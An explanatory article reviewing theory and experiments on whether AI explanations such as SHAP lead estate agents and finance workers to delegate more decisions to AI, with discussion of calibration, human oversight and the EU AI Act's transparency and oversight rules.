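# Do explanations make people delegate more decisions to AI? The evidence and the role of domain expertise

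## What it means to delegate to an AI and to have it explained

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods for explaining AI systems whose workings are otherwise hidden. An explanation here is information shown to a user about how a system reaches its outputs, either in general or in one case. Lawmakers promote explanations partly because they expect them to keep people in control of decisions. On this reasoning, a loan officer who can see why a system gave an applicant a low score should find it easier to spot a mistake and overrule the system.

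Explanations could also lead people to delegate more, by reassuring them or by making them doubt their own judgment. Experimenters have seen delegation increase in this way. Estate agents, for instance, delegated more apartment valuations to an AI when they got explanations. In other experiments, explanations led people to overrule the AI.

People who write transparency rules need to know which of these to expect. Extra delegation does the decision no harm when the AI is more accurate than the person, but if the person would have caught an error, a rule meant to protect human control has weakened it. Knowledge of the subject might increase or reduce delegation, since an experienced valuer is better able both to decide alone and to recognise a sensible model.

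### One valuation and two ways to explain it

In an invented example, an estate agent must price a 90-square-metre flat next to a park, and an AI system trained on past sales predicts €400,000. If she sees only that price, she is in what experimenters call the black-box condition, the comparison group that gets the AI without an explanation. Predictions without explanations are common because the most accurate models for large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) pointed out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

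A local explanation accounts for one output. For example, it might state that the average prediction is €300,000, the floor area adds €70,000 and the park adds €30,000. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method produces such explanations by giving each input, or "feature", a value for the prediction being explained. These values add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. The idea comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a payout among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes each feature in SHAP as a player and the prediction as the payout.

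Sharing is not straightforward, because what one input adds depends on which others the model already has. Suppose the expected prediction is €320,000 when the model knows only about the park, and €360,000 when it knows only the floor area. The park then adds €20,000 if it comes first. If it comes after the floor area it adds €40,000, because in this invented market buyers of large flats pay more for a park. SHAP takes the average over the possible orders, which gives the park €30,000. The floor area adds €60,000 or €80,000 depending on the order, so it gets €70,000. *Shapley Values and Additive Explanations* gives the general formula for the value of input *j* when there are *p* inputs:

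φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of inputs other than *j*, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the expected prediction when the model has only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before *j*. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Shapley Values*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook, gives the example of an apartment with four features: its area, its floor, a park nearby and a ban on cats. Calculating the contribution of the cat ban alone requires comparing the predicted price with and without the ban for each of the eight combinations of the other three features. The method fills in any feature left out of a combination with random values from other apartments in the data.

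A global explanation describes how the model uses each input on average across all cases. The agent might read that floor area shifts predicted prices by €45,000 on average and closeness to a park by €12,000. One way to get such figures is to aggregate the local contributions of many flats. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper by Lundberg and Lee, notes that people historically considered a model interpretable if they could summarise its behaviour as a whole, whereas newer methods summarise a complex model only for a single prediction. Property researchers already use both kinds of explanation. In 2025, for example, Bachmann applied SHAP to three kinds of model of German residential rents.

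The global explanation lets the agent judge whether the model weighs factors roughly as she would, but it doesn't show why this flat was valued at €400,000. The local explanation does, though it is easy to read too much into it. SHAP values describe how the model's prediction changes, not causal effects, so the €30,000 doesn't mean that a new park would raise a flat's price by that amount. The model may be wrong about the value of parks, and SHAP would still accurately describe how it reached its valuation.

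### Delegation, reliance and authority

Suppose now that the agent can choose, before she sees any price, to let the AI value the flat. She would then be delegating, which means giving the AI the decision itself, usually without knowing what it will decide. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) treats delegation as a choice about individual instances of a task, so the agent could delegate the ordinary two-room flats and value the converted water tower herself.

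In decision support, by contrast, the agent has €370,000 in mind, sees the AI's price of €400,000, and enters the final price herself. Reliance means following the AI's advice. Overreliance means following the AI, or delegating to it, when she would have done better alone.

Experimenters measure delegation as the share of cases that people hand over to the AI, and reliance as how often or how far people's final answers follow the AI's. A finding about one may not hold for the other, because a person can accept nearly every recommendation and still refuse to hand over the final decision. Many people seem to prefer this. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), an online survey of 289 people in the United States, found a preference for letting AI carry out large parts of a task while humans kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Explanations also differ in timing. A global explanation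 can come before the AI has produced any output, whereas a local one concerns a particular output, so its reader has usually learned something about what the AI would decide.

A person with the right to make a decision may not control it in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. The paper is about human hierarchies, such as shareholders and boards or thesis advisers and students. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart, she will approve the subordinate's proposal, because intervening without that information risks a worse choice. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

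In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate's proposal prevails whenever the subordinate is informed and the superior is not. Similarly, if the agent properly investigates one flat valuation in five and the AI has a price for every flat, the AI's price stands in the other four, although the agent signs all of them. They list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates, and anyone with a queue of AI outputs to approve will recognise both.

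The analogy is limited because a valuation model has no private aims. The subordinate in their theory does, such as perks or a career, and he works harder when the superior cannot overrule him. They weigh that benefit against the control the superior loses by delegating. The part about information still applies to AI, and it explains why it matters so much how hard a case is to check. A person who lacks the time or means to look into a case has formal authority over it but little real control.

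### How a reliable AI can reduce human effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to a workplace with an AI. An employer first gives the final decision to either a worker or the AI. The worker then chooses how much effort to put into finding out what each option would bring. The one without the final decision reports its findings, and the other picks an option.

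The AI identifies the payoffs with probability E, without any effort cost. The worker identifies them with probability e, at a cost g(e) that rises more and more steeply. The worker gets a benefit b from the option he likes best, and a fraction β of that benefit from the option that the employer likes best, which is the one the AI recommends. He stops adding effort when the cost of a little more equals what it would bring him:

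- if the worker has the final decision: g′(e) = (1 − Eβ)b
- if the AI has the final decision: g′(e) = (1 − E)b

When the AI decides, the worker's findings count only if the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. When the worker decides, his findings always count, but he can fall back on the AI's recommendation. He therefore works at least as hard when he decides as when the AI does. Under either arrangement he works less as the AI improves, a danger Athey and colleagues describe as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". In the paper's simple case, with b = 1 and a cost of e²/2, suppose β is 0.5. If the AI's reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the worker's effort falls from 0.75 to 0.60 when he decides, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when the AI does.

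An AI can leave the employer worse off. Suppose the employer and the worker want exactly the same thing and the AI has the final decision. In the simple case, the employer's payoff, as a fraction of the best possible one, is E + (1 − E)², where E is the probability that the AI finds the best option. The payoff is 1 with no AI or a perfect AI, but only 0.75 with an AI that finds the best option half the time. This result depends heavily on the chosen cost function, under which a worker without an AI finds the best option every time. Athey and colleagues also show that the employer always wants the better AI if the worker's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, or if the worker's aims are far enough from the employer's. If effort responds strongly, the employer may choose a less reliable AI, or one whose recommendations the worker dislikes, so that the worker keeps searching for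 the best option.

All of this is theory without supporting data, and the setting differs from that of most experiments on explanations. In the model the employer allocates the decision, whereas in a delegation experiment the user does. The model also assumes that everybody knows how good the AI is, so explanations have no role in it. In practice, an estate agent using a new valuation tool has to guess both its E and her own accuracy.

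### A rule for when to delegate

For someone in her position a simple rule is to delegate when

A > S − c + k

where A is the payoff she expects if the AI decides, S the payoff she expects if she decides, c the cost of her own effort, and k the value she places on keeping control.

Suppose the agent earns €100 whenever a valuation is within 5% of the sale price. She believes that the AI achieves this 65% of the time and that she does 75% of the time. She puts the effort of making her own valuation at €15 and the value of keeping the decision at €10. Delegating is then worth €65 to her on average, and valuing the flat herself is worth 75 − 15 + 10, or €70, so she does it herself. Without the €10 for control, her own valuation would be worth only €60, and she would delegate even though she thinks she is the better valuer.

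She may also be able to check the AI's price before she signs. Suppose checking would raise her chance of success to 85% but take €35 worth of her time. She keeps control, so this option is worth 85 − 35 + 10, or €60. An explanation could change any of these numbers.

| What the explanation changes | AI decides | She decides alone | She checks the AI's price | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
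| Nothing (black box) | €65 | €70 | €60 | decide alone |
| She now thinks the AI succeeds 80% of the time | €80 | €70 | €60 | delegate |
| She now thinks the AI succeeds 50% of the time | €50 | €70 | €60 | decide alone |
| She now thinks she succeeds 60% of the time | €65 | €55 | €60 | delegate |
| Checking now costs €10 | €65 | €70 | €85 | check the AI's price |

An explanation can affect how much a real estate agent delegates, most obviously by changing what she believes about the AI. If it gives floor area and location the weight she would give them, she may think better of the AI. If it leaves out the building's condition, she may think less of it. An explanation can also change what she believes about herself. If she sees the model use a factor she has never considered, she may wonder what else she has missed, and she would then delegate more without thinking any better of the AI.

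Lowering the cost of checking has a different effect, because it makes staying involved more worthwhile. One explanation may have several of these effects at once. If it raised her estimate of the AI's accuracy to 80% and cut the cost of checking to €10, she would check rather than delegate, because checking would be worth €85 and delegating €80.

Domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the task's subject matter rather than of AI, affects every part of the rule. An expert probably has a higher S and needs less effort for a routine case, and both are reasons to keep the decision. But an expert's time may be worth more elsewhere, which raises c. An expert can also get more out of an explanation. Someone who knows the local market will be able to tell good weights from bad, whereas a newcomer would see only numbers and accept bad weights too. An explanation could therefore make experts delegate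 more when the model looks right to them and less when it looks wrong. Only experiments can show which effect is larger, because the theory does not predict it.

The rule also depends entirely on beliefs, which can be wrong. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence in their own performance matches their actual performance. If the agent expects to succeed 75% of the time but actually succeeds 55% of the time, keeping the decision is really worth €50 to her, and she would do better to delegate.

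Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, found this sort of failure in a classification task, where people delegated badly because they could not assess their own capabilities correctly. In the journal version, they report that humans and AI together could outperform the AI alone, but only when the AI passed cases to the humans. Letting the humans delegate to the AI did not achieve this. Dislike of algorithms did not explain the poor delegation, since the subjects tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy that the researchers gave them. An explanation that describes only the AI would not obviously help people judge their own abilities better.

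### Reluctance to hand over a decision

Economists have measured the value of control, k. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) had participants either keep a decision about a project or pass it to another person. Each participant set the minimum effort the other person would have to put in to be given the decision. At that minimum, the participant is indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up.

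At that point of indifference, keeping the decision and delegating it are each equivalent to a lottery with a known chance of a known payoff. The researchers later presented the same lotteries without mentioning delegation and asked participants what sure sum each was worth to them. If participants had cared only about the money, they should have valued the two lotteries equally. On average they valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more, so they had been giving up money to keep control. The pattern held across ten versions of the game, and the value of control grew with the stakes. At that rate, an estate agent whose own work nets her €60 would want about €70 from a delegate before she delegated, which matches the €10 premium in the example.

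The delegate in those games was human. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) compared human and AI delegates in two laboratory experiments with real incentives, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the delegate performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf take this as a sign that apparent distrust of algorithms may be mostly a wish to decide for oneself. How strong that wish is probably varies with the task. Schaap (2025) asked people to choose between automated systems with different mixes of control and benefit, and found that the trade-off depended on the context.

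If people delegate too little to begin with, then when explanations raise delegation in an experiment, some of the increase may be a correction. We can call it overreliance only if we know that people would have done better alone on the cases they handed over.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is based on the expectation that transparency helps people stay in control. *Article 13* requires systems classed as high-risk to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy and limitations. They must also describe its technical means of providing information to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not require a local explanation for each decision.

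The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on an output.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the power to reverse an output gives the overseer formal authority. Whether she has real authority depends on how much time and information she has for each case, which is harder to secure by law. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, concludes that by focusing on providers, the companies that supply the systems, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also says that a requirement about awareness is difficult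 to enforce.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, the National Law Review reports. Recital 40 of the amending regulation, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give the new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The recital attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and guidance and the late establishment of national authorities. The National Law Review's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess a buyer's credit, but not tools that only value flats.

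## Real estate agents who could hand apartment valuations to an AI

*Please take over* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) is the most direct study of whether explanations make professionals delegate more. It studied real estate agents who could leave the valuation of an apartment to an AI system. As a group, the agents were more inclined to delegate when they got an explanation of how the system worked.

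Agents with extensive domain knowledge generally delegated more and minimized their own effort when they got explanations. Agents with limited knowledge did so only if the explanation matched what they already believed about how an apartment's features affect its listing price.

In their abstract, Bauer and colleagues state these results without figures and don't describe how they measured knowledge, belief match or effort. The measure of knowledge matters because years of experience, test scores and agents' own ratings of their expertise could each be used, and an agent might score high on one but not the others. The results also seem to mean that knowledgeable agents delegated more with explanations than without them, which doesn't tell us whether they delegated more than their less knowledgeable colleagues.

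The study is a working paper from the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE in Germany. It is under review at MISQ, an information systems journal, according to Bauer's publication list at the University of Mannheim, so the results could still change.

Bauer and colleagues also developed a formal framework. *Please take over* cites Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, its adaptation to AI by Athey and colleagues, and experiments in which Bartling and colleagues measured how much people value control. The framework therefore probably treats delegation as a trade-off between control, information and effort, as those works do.

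An agent who stops thinking about a flat after delegating its valuation is behaving as the model by Athey and colleagues predicts. It would be more worrying if agents also put less effort into valuing the flats they kept. The abstract's wording fits either case.

### Why experts might delegate more

Bauer and colleagues give no reason in the abstract for the experts' behaviour, so any account of it is conjecture. Perhaps the experts could tell a sensible model from a bad one, and this one looked sensible to them. If so, they should delegate less when shown an explanation of a bad model, which experimenters could test.

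Experts may also have better uses for their time, though this alone can't explain the finding. The agent in the earlier example expected €65 from delegating and €70 from valuing the flat herself, after subtracting €15 for effort. If she valued her effort at €25, doing the valuation herself would be worth only €60, and she would delegate with or without an explanation. If she valued it at €19, doing the valuation herself would be worth €66, and she would delegate if an explanation raised her estimate of the AI by just two percentage points. A small improvement in a busy expert's opinion of the AI might therefore change her decision.

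Explanations may also make experts doubt themselves. In a later experiment on the same kind of task, *Knowing (not) to know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations lowered estate agents' confidence in their own valuations. Knowledgeable agents may have more confidence to lose, but this is also a guess.

### Belief match among less knowledgeable agents

For agents with limited knowledge, the abstract does give a condition, agreement with their prior beliefs. This makes sense for an agent who has little else to judge a model by. If the model's output matches her beliefs, she may take that as a sign of its quality. If it conflicts with them, she can't easily tell which is wrong, and her doubt about the model may offset her doubt about herself.

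However, the beliefs of the least knowledgeable agents are probably the least reliable test of a model. In the later experiment, the AI's explanation showed higher predicted prices for very old and very new apartments than for those from the 1960s. This would contradict a newcomer's assumption that newer is always better. On Bauer and colleagues' finding, she would not delegate more after seeing the explanation, even though it may reflect a pattern she had missed. She would be more easily persuaded to delegate to a model whose explanation matched her mistaken assumption.

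In a study by von Zahn and colleagues, explanations changed people's confidence only when the AI's logic differed from their own, which is close to the opposite of the result for estate agents. However, the participants were finance and insurance workers predicting loan repayments, so the study does not directly contradict that result.

### Whether control is lost

Bauer and colleagues conclude that explainability may transfer control from humans to AI "under the veil of transparency". Delegation transfers control almost by definition, since a person who delegates a decision no longer makes it. But "veil" also implies that a measure meant to protect people's control has lulled them into giving it up. A rise in delegation isn't enough to show this, because the AI may value those flats better than the agents would.

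The abstract of *Please take over* has no results on accuracy, but the later experiment does. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, the journal version of the 2025 paper, gives these average errors for 149 German estate agents who could delegate valuations to an AI:

| Who valued the apartments | Average error |
|---|---|
| Agents and AI, without explanations | €335,426 |
| Agents and AI, with explanations | €183,929 |
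| AI alone | €113,524 |
| Whichever of the two was better suited to each apartment | €92,450 |

On average, the agents would have done better to delegate every valuation. Those who got explanations delegated more and came closer to the AI's accuracy, so the extra delegation in that experiment looks like a correction rather than overreliance. Some of it may still have been a mistake, because the AI was not the better choice for every apartment (last row). In a research talk at the University of St. Gallen, Bauer presented explanations more favourably than the word "veil" implies, exploring how they can help people make better decisions about when to delegate.

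The AI's advantage might be smaller in ordinary work. In the experiment, the agents and the AI had the same eight characteristics of each apartment, and the agents spent about 12 minutes on the whole study. An agent who has walked through an apartment may know about a damp wall or a noisy bar downstairs that isn't in any model's data. If an explanation persuaded her to let the AI value that apartment, the valuation would miss what she knew.

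Agents in the experiment also gave up more control than the AI Act envisages for high-risk systems. They did not see the AI's price before delegating and could not change it afterwards, whereas Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to reverse an output. Bauer and colleagues' result on effort may therefore matter more for the law than their result on delegation, because someone who can overrule an AI but no longer studies the cases has only formal authority. An explanation that reassured someone into that position could fairly be called a "veil". Evidence that explanations have this effect would have to come from people who keep the final decision.

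### Possible overlap with the 2025 experiment

The later experiment seems to confirm that estate agents delegate more when they get explanations, but it may not be independent evidence. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz are three of its five authors, and the task is nearly identical. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports recruiting the 149 agents with the help of ABG Real Estate Group, Nassauische Heimstätte and Norstat. It dates its second experiment, on loans, to April 2025 but gives no date for the one with estate agents, and it does not cite *Please take over*.

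These details don't settle whether the two papers use the same agents. Unless the authors clarify this, it is safer to count the papers as one piece of evidence about estate agents than as a finding and its replication. If the agents are the same, the accuracy figures apply directly to *Please take over*, and the agents probably had good reason to hand over most of the control they gave the AI.

Some of the same people may also have taken part in a third study, *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023). In that study, experts from the real estate industry estimated listing prices for German apartments themselves, and the AI only gave advice.

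## How explanations lowered professionals' confidence and raised delegation

Estate agents who got explanations became less confident in their own valuations, and *Knowing (Not) to Know* examines whether this is why they delegated more. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues published the paper in *Information Systems Research* on 8 December 2025. It reports two experiments, one with estate agents and one with finance and insurance workers, motivated by the problem that people who delegate to an AI often don't know which tasks they themselves do badly.

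### Why people delegate badly

People can do the tasks they are sure about and delegate the rest to AI. Delegating a task they would get wrong anyway can't make the result worse, however poor the AI is. But this rule only works if they can tell which tasks they would get wrong. Fügener and colleagues call this ability "metaknowledge" and ran a series of experiments to find out whether people have enough of it.

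In August 2018, researchers paid 449 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to classify 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. The workers chose one of ten categories for each photograph and earned five cents for every correct answer. Some could pass any photograph to an AI, an image classifier called GoogLeNet, without seeing its answer.

The researchers also simulated the reverse arrangement, in which the AI passed a photograph to a person whenever it estimated its chance of being right at below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

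| Who classified the photographs | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

A perfect division of the work between people and the AI would have reached 89.9%, and the AI alone came close to that. People who could delegate did worse than if they had handed over everything, and their lead over people working alone was small enough to be due to chance.

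People delegated poorly on the hard photographs. Among photographs that at least 70% of people could classify, they delegated more as difficulty rose, from about 2% of the easiest to about 18% of the hardest. Among harder photographs, the rate stayed at roughly 18%, whether 60% of people could classify the photograph or only 20%.

A second experiment, with 453 people, tested whether people only lacked a good rule for delegating. Participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4, and one group was advised to delegate every photograph they rated below 4. That group delegated 34% of the photographs, compared with 13% in the group without advice, but its accuracy was only 76.7%, compared with 74.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. In another group, the computer enforced the rule. Accuracy in that group was 77.5%, significantly higher than in the group without advice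 but only level with the AI's.

The rule did so little because it relied on people's sense of certainty, which was unreliable on hard photographs. Certainty was still somewhat informative overall. When people without advice kept a photograph rather than delegating it, they classified it correctly 43% of the time at the lowest level of certainty and 87% at the highest. But on average they felt no less certain about the very hardest photographs than about moderately hard ones.

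Feedback did not help either in a third experiment, in 2021. Participants who saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every photograph delegated 12.4% of photographs, against 12.0% for those without feedback. *Enhancing AI Use*, an experimental paper in the same journal, found that people delegated more often and chose cases better when they were shown both how certain the AI was before they delegated and, afterwards, whether it had been right. Showing only one of these either did not improve joint performance or harmed it.

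Fügener and colleagues chose a task that needs no training. They doubted that experts would have better metaknowledge, the ability to judge what one does and doesn't know, and cited research in which training barely improved it and experts sometimes had less of it than novices. The estate agents in *Knowing (Not) to Know* had very little metaknowledge.

### How the experiment with estate agents worked

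The agents predicted the listing prices of four apartments in large German cities. The researchers drew the apartments at random from a pool of 200 listings. A prediction counted as accurate if it came within 10% of the listing price. The ten agents with the most accurate predictions each won €50.

All the agents first saw three example apartments with the AI's predicted prices but not the actual prices, so they could not work out how accurate the AI was. A randomly chosen group also got a global explanation, a set of eight SHAP plots that each showed how the predicted price changed with one characteristic, such as living space or year of construction. This group also saw local explanations for the three examples, but not for the apartments it later had to value.

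Each agent estimated, on a scale from 0% to 100%, how well she and the AI would do. She then decided for each apartment, without knowing the AI's price, whether to value it herself or delegate it to the AI. She could not take back a delegated apartment, and she learned the results only at the end.

After deciding which apartments to delegate, she still had to value all four, though her own figures for the delegated ones did not count towards the bonus. Delegating therefore saved her no work, which removes *c*, the cost of effort, from the rule for when to delegate. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of beliefs. In ordinary work, however, delegating does save an agent time, and explanations might then have a larger or smaller effect.

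Agents without explanations delegated 41% of the apartments they had looked at, and those with explanations delegated 54%. The increase came largely from apartments in Munich and Berlin, where delegation rose by 37 and 31 percentage points, respectively. The plots had shown that location had a strong and variable effect on the AI's prices in these cities. The researchers suggest that agents took this as a sign that prices there are hard to predict. If so, the explanations gave agents a reason to doubt their own judgment about particular markets, which is more useful than a general loss of confidence.

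All the participants were professionals, but the researchers used experience only as a statistical control. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the response depended on expertise, as it did in Bauer and colleagues' *Please take over*.

### The overconfidence gap

To measure calibration, the researchers subtracted each agent's actual accuracy from the accuracy she had expected. A score of zero means that she judged herself correctly, and a positive score means that she was overconfident. The group averages are:

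- without explanations: 54.2 − 10.8 = 43.4 percentage points
- with explanations: 43.7 − 14.4 = 29.3 percentage points

The paper gives the first gap as 43.3 points, presumably calculated from unrounded figures. The gap was about 14 points, or roughly a third, smaller among agents with explanations. Lower confidence accounts for 10.5 of those points and higher accuracy for the other 3.6, but a difference in accuracy that small could easily be due to chance.

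Agents in both groups did very badly. Even with explanations, fewer than one in six of their valuations came within 10% of the listing price, and they expected to be right three times as often as they were. Explanations reduced their overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

Agents with explanations also expected the AI to be more accurate, at 68.7% rather than 63.8%. This difference isn't statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the agents reassessed themselves and not the AI. That may be too strong, because someone deciding whether to delegate may well compare their own accuracy with the AI's. On average, the AI's expected lead over the agent was 25 points with explanations and 9.6 points without. Taken at face value, about two-thirds of that increase came from lower self-confidence and one-third from a better opinion of the AI. With only 149 agents, the experiment can't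 rule out that both mattered.

### Whether agents handed over the right apartments

The researchers also conclude that explanations helped agents delegate more effectively, because agents became better at handing over the apartments they would have valued badly. On the apartments they kept, agents with explanations were off by an average of €289,856, compared with €477,712 for agents without them. On the apartments they handed over, the AI was off by an average of €91,992 in the group with explanations and €130,366 in the group without, a difference that is only marginally significant.

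This conclusion is weak because the AI was so much better than the agents that delegating more apartments to it would have reduced the joint error almost regardless of which ones the agents chose.

A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement this could explain. Suppose the agents without explanations had delegated 54% of apartments instead of 41%, picking the additional ones at random from those they had kept. Suppose also that the AI had made its average error of €113,524 on them. The joint error would then have been:

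0.46 × €477,712 + 0.41 × €130,366 + 0.13 × €113,524 ≈ €288,000

The joint error without explanations was €335,426, and delegating more decisions at random would have cut it by about €47,000. The difference between the groups was about €151,000, so more delegation by itself explains a little under a third of the improvement. The rest must come from better choices, better valuations, or chance differences between the agents and apartments in the two groups.

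To separate better delegation choices from better valuations, the researchers had each agent make one of her four delegation decisions blind, before she saw anything about the apartment. An agent who decides blind can't pick out the apartments she would value badly. But if the explanations had taught her to value apartments better, she should also have made smaller errors on the apartments she blindly chose to value herself.

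Explanations reduced agents' average error by €173,565 on apartments they chose to value themselves after seeing the details, but raised it by a negligible €718 when they made that choice without seeing the details. The researchers infer that agents had become better at choosing which apartments to value themselves, but not at valuing them. This inference is supported by the findings that explanations did not change how agents weighed the apartments' characteristics in their own valuations and did not help them guess the AI's prices.

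However, the blind test is weak. Agents kept only 77 apartments blind across both groups, and the effect on these differs from the effect on the others only at the 10% significance level, so a moderate amount of learning could have gone unnoticed.

The same analysis also contains a stranger result. Adding its estimates to the average error of agents without explanations gives these approximate errors for the apartments that agents kept:

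| When the agent decided | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the apartment's details | €478,000 | €304,000 |
| Blind | €339,000 | €339,000 |

Without explanations, agents did worse on apartments they had looked at and chosen to keep than on those they had kept without looking. Looking seems to have misled them, perhaps because they kept apartments that seemed easy to value but weren't. With explanations, looking helped, but only by about €35,000. If these estimates are right, the explanations mainly stopped agents from choosing badly, and left them choosing slightly better than at random. The gap between the two figures in the left-hand column is significant only at the 10% level, so it may partly be due to chance.

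The researchers judged the choices by average error in euros, which gives the most weight to expensive apartments and can change a lot because of a few very large errors. But the agents were competing for a bonus by trying to come within 10% of the price, which counted equally for cheap and expensive apartments. An agent could have chosen sensibly with the bonus in mind and still done poorly on the researchers' measure.

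### How much came from calibration and how much from trust

The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect came from better calibration. After adjusting for agents' characteristics, they estimated that explanations raised delegation by 20.5 percentage points in total, compared with 13 points in the raw figures. When they also accounted for calibration, the effect shrank to 15.9 points. By this estimate, better calibration accounted for about 23% of the extra delegation, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 38%.

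Calibration accounted for an estimated 38% of the reduction in errors on the apartments that agents kept, but the interval runs from 21% to 133%, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to all of it. Calibration did not detectably contribute to the AI's smaller errors on the apartments that agents handed over.

Trust in the AI also rose, by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and accounted for 31.4% of the extra delegation. This was a larger share than calibration accounted for, though the two intervals overlap. Trust did not explain why agents chose apartments better. The researchers later include increased trust among the possible causes they have ruled out, but their figures support this only for the quality of delegation. Trust seems to have mattered at least as much as calibration for how much agents delegated.

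All of these shares are fairly uncertain, because the researchers randomised only the explanations, not calibration or trust. The agents answered questions about trust in AI in a closing questionnaire, after they had seen how well the AI had done. If the trust scores come from that questionnaire, they may partly reflect the results of delegating. The calibration measure includes the agent's actual accuracy, so an agent who values apartments badly will have both a wider overconfidence gap and larger errors, even if her confidence had no bearing on which apartments she chose to value herself. The researchers used a statistical technique meant to address such problems, but it relies on assumptions that the experiment could not test.

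### Loans that people judge well and loans they judge badly

An agent can be well calibrated overall and still delegate badly. Suppose she expects to value two out of three apartments correctly, and does. She is perfectly calibrated, but if she is least sure about one of the two she gets right, she may delegate that one and keep the one she gets wrong. To delegate well, she also needs to feel more confident about the cases she will get right than about the ones she will get wrong, an ability psychologists call resolution.

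The experiment with estate agents could not measure resolution, because participants reported their confidence only once, not for each apartment. In the second experiment, in April 2025, participants reported it every time. The researchers recruited 200 finance and insurance workers through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and analysed data from 152 of them after excluding those who had not paid attention. These participants probably had less domain expertise than the estate agents, because a job in insurance does not make someone an expert on lending.

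They had to predict whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans from LendingClub, a platform where individuals lent to one another. They saw six facts about each loan, including the borrower's income and job title, and knew that half of the loans had ended in default. As before, one group got global explanations, though this time the plots came with a written description. Nobody saw the AI's prediction before deciding whether to delegate. The researchers chose loans because people may think that judging a borrower requires human judgment. Participants expected the AI to outperform them by only 5.5 percentage points, whereas the estate agents had expected a gap of 16.4 points.

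The main results were similar but smaller. Explanations raised delegation from 53.5% to 59.1%, and the share of loans that participants and the AI together predicted correctly from 63.2% to 66%. The overconfidence gap shrank from 11.8 points to 4.2. Participants' opinion of the AI did not improve, so the evidence that self-doubt drove the extra delegation is stronger here than among the estate agents. In the mediation analysis, lower confidence about individual loans accounted for 104% of the extra delegation. A figure above 100% means that delegation would not have risen without the fall in confidence.

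To study resolution, the researchers sorted the loans by how well an earlier group of participants had judged them without AI. They classed a loan as one that people judge well if at least 70% of this group had got it right. About 70% of the loans did not meet this threshold.

| | Loans people judge well | Loans people judge badly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the earlier group | 80.5% | 46.2% |
| Confidence without explanations | 69.8% | 67.5% |
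| Confidence with explanations | 66.2% | 61.0% |

Without explanations, participants were almost equally confident about both categories, although accuracy differed by 34 points. With explanations, the difference in confidence grew from 2.3 points to 5.2. This improved resolution, but participants could still barely tell which loans they would get wrong.

Explanations made participants' confidence more accurate on some loans and less accurate on others. On the badly judged loans, confidence fell by 6.5 points, which brought it closer to the truth because the earlier group had done worse than chance on them. On the well-judged loans, participants had already underestimated themselves, and explanations lowered their confidence by a further 3.6 points. An earlier working-paper version of *Knowing (Not) to Know* mentions this drawback in its abstract. In the journal version, the researchers warn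 that some experts may come to undervalue their abilities and delegate cases they would have judged well.

There is little sign of this in the experiment. Explanations significantly increased delegation only for the badly judged loans. The increase for the well-judged loans was not significant, though an experiment with 152 participants could have missed a small harmful effect. The categories also describe what people in general find difficult. A participant who was good at judging a kind of loan that most people misjudge would have been wrong to lose confidence in her judgment, but this analysis would count that loss as an improvement.

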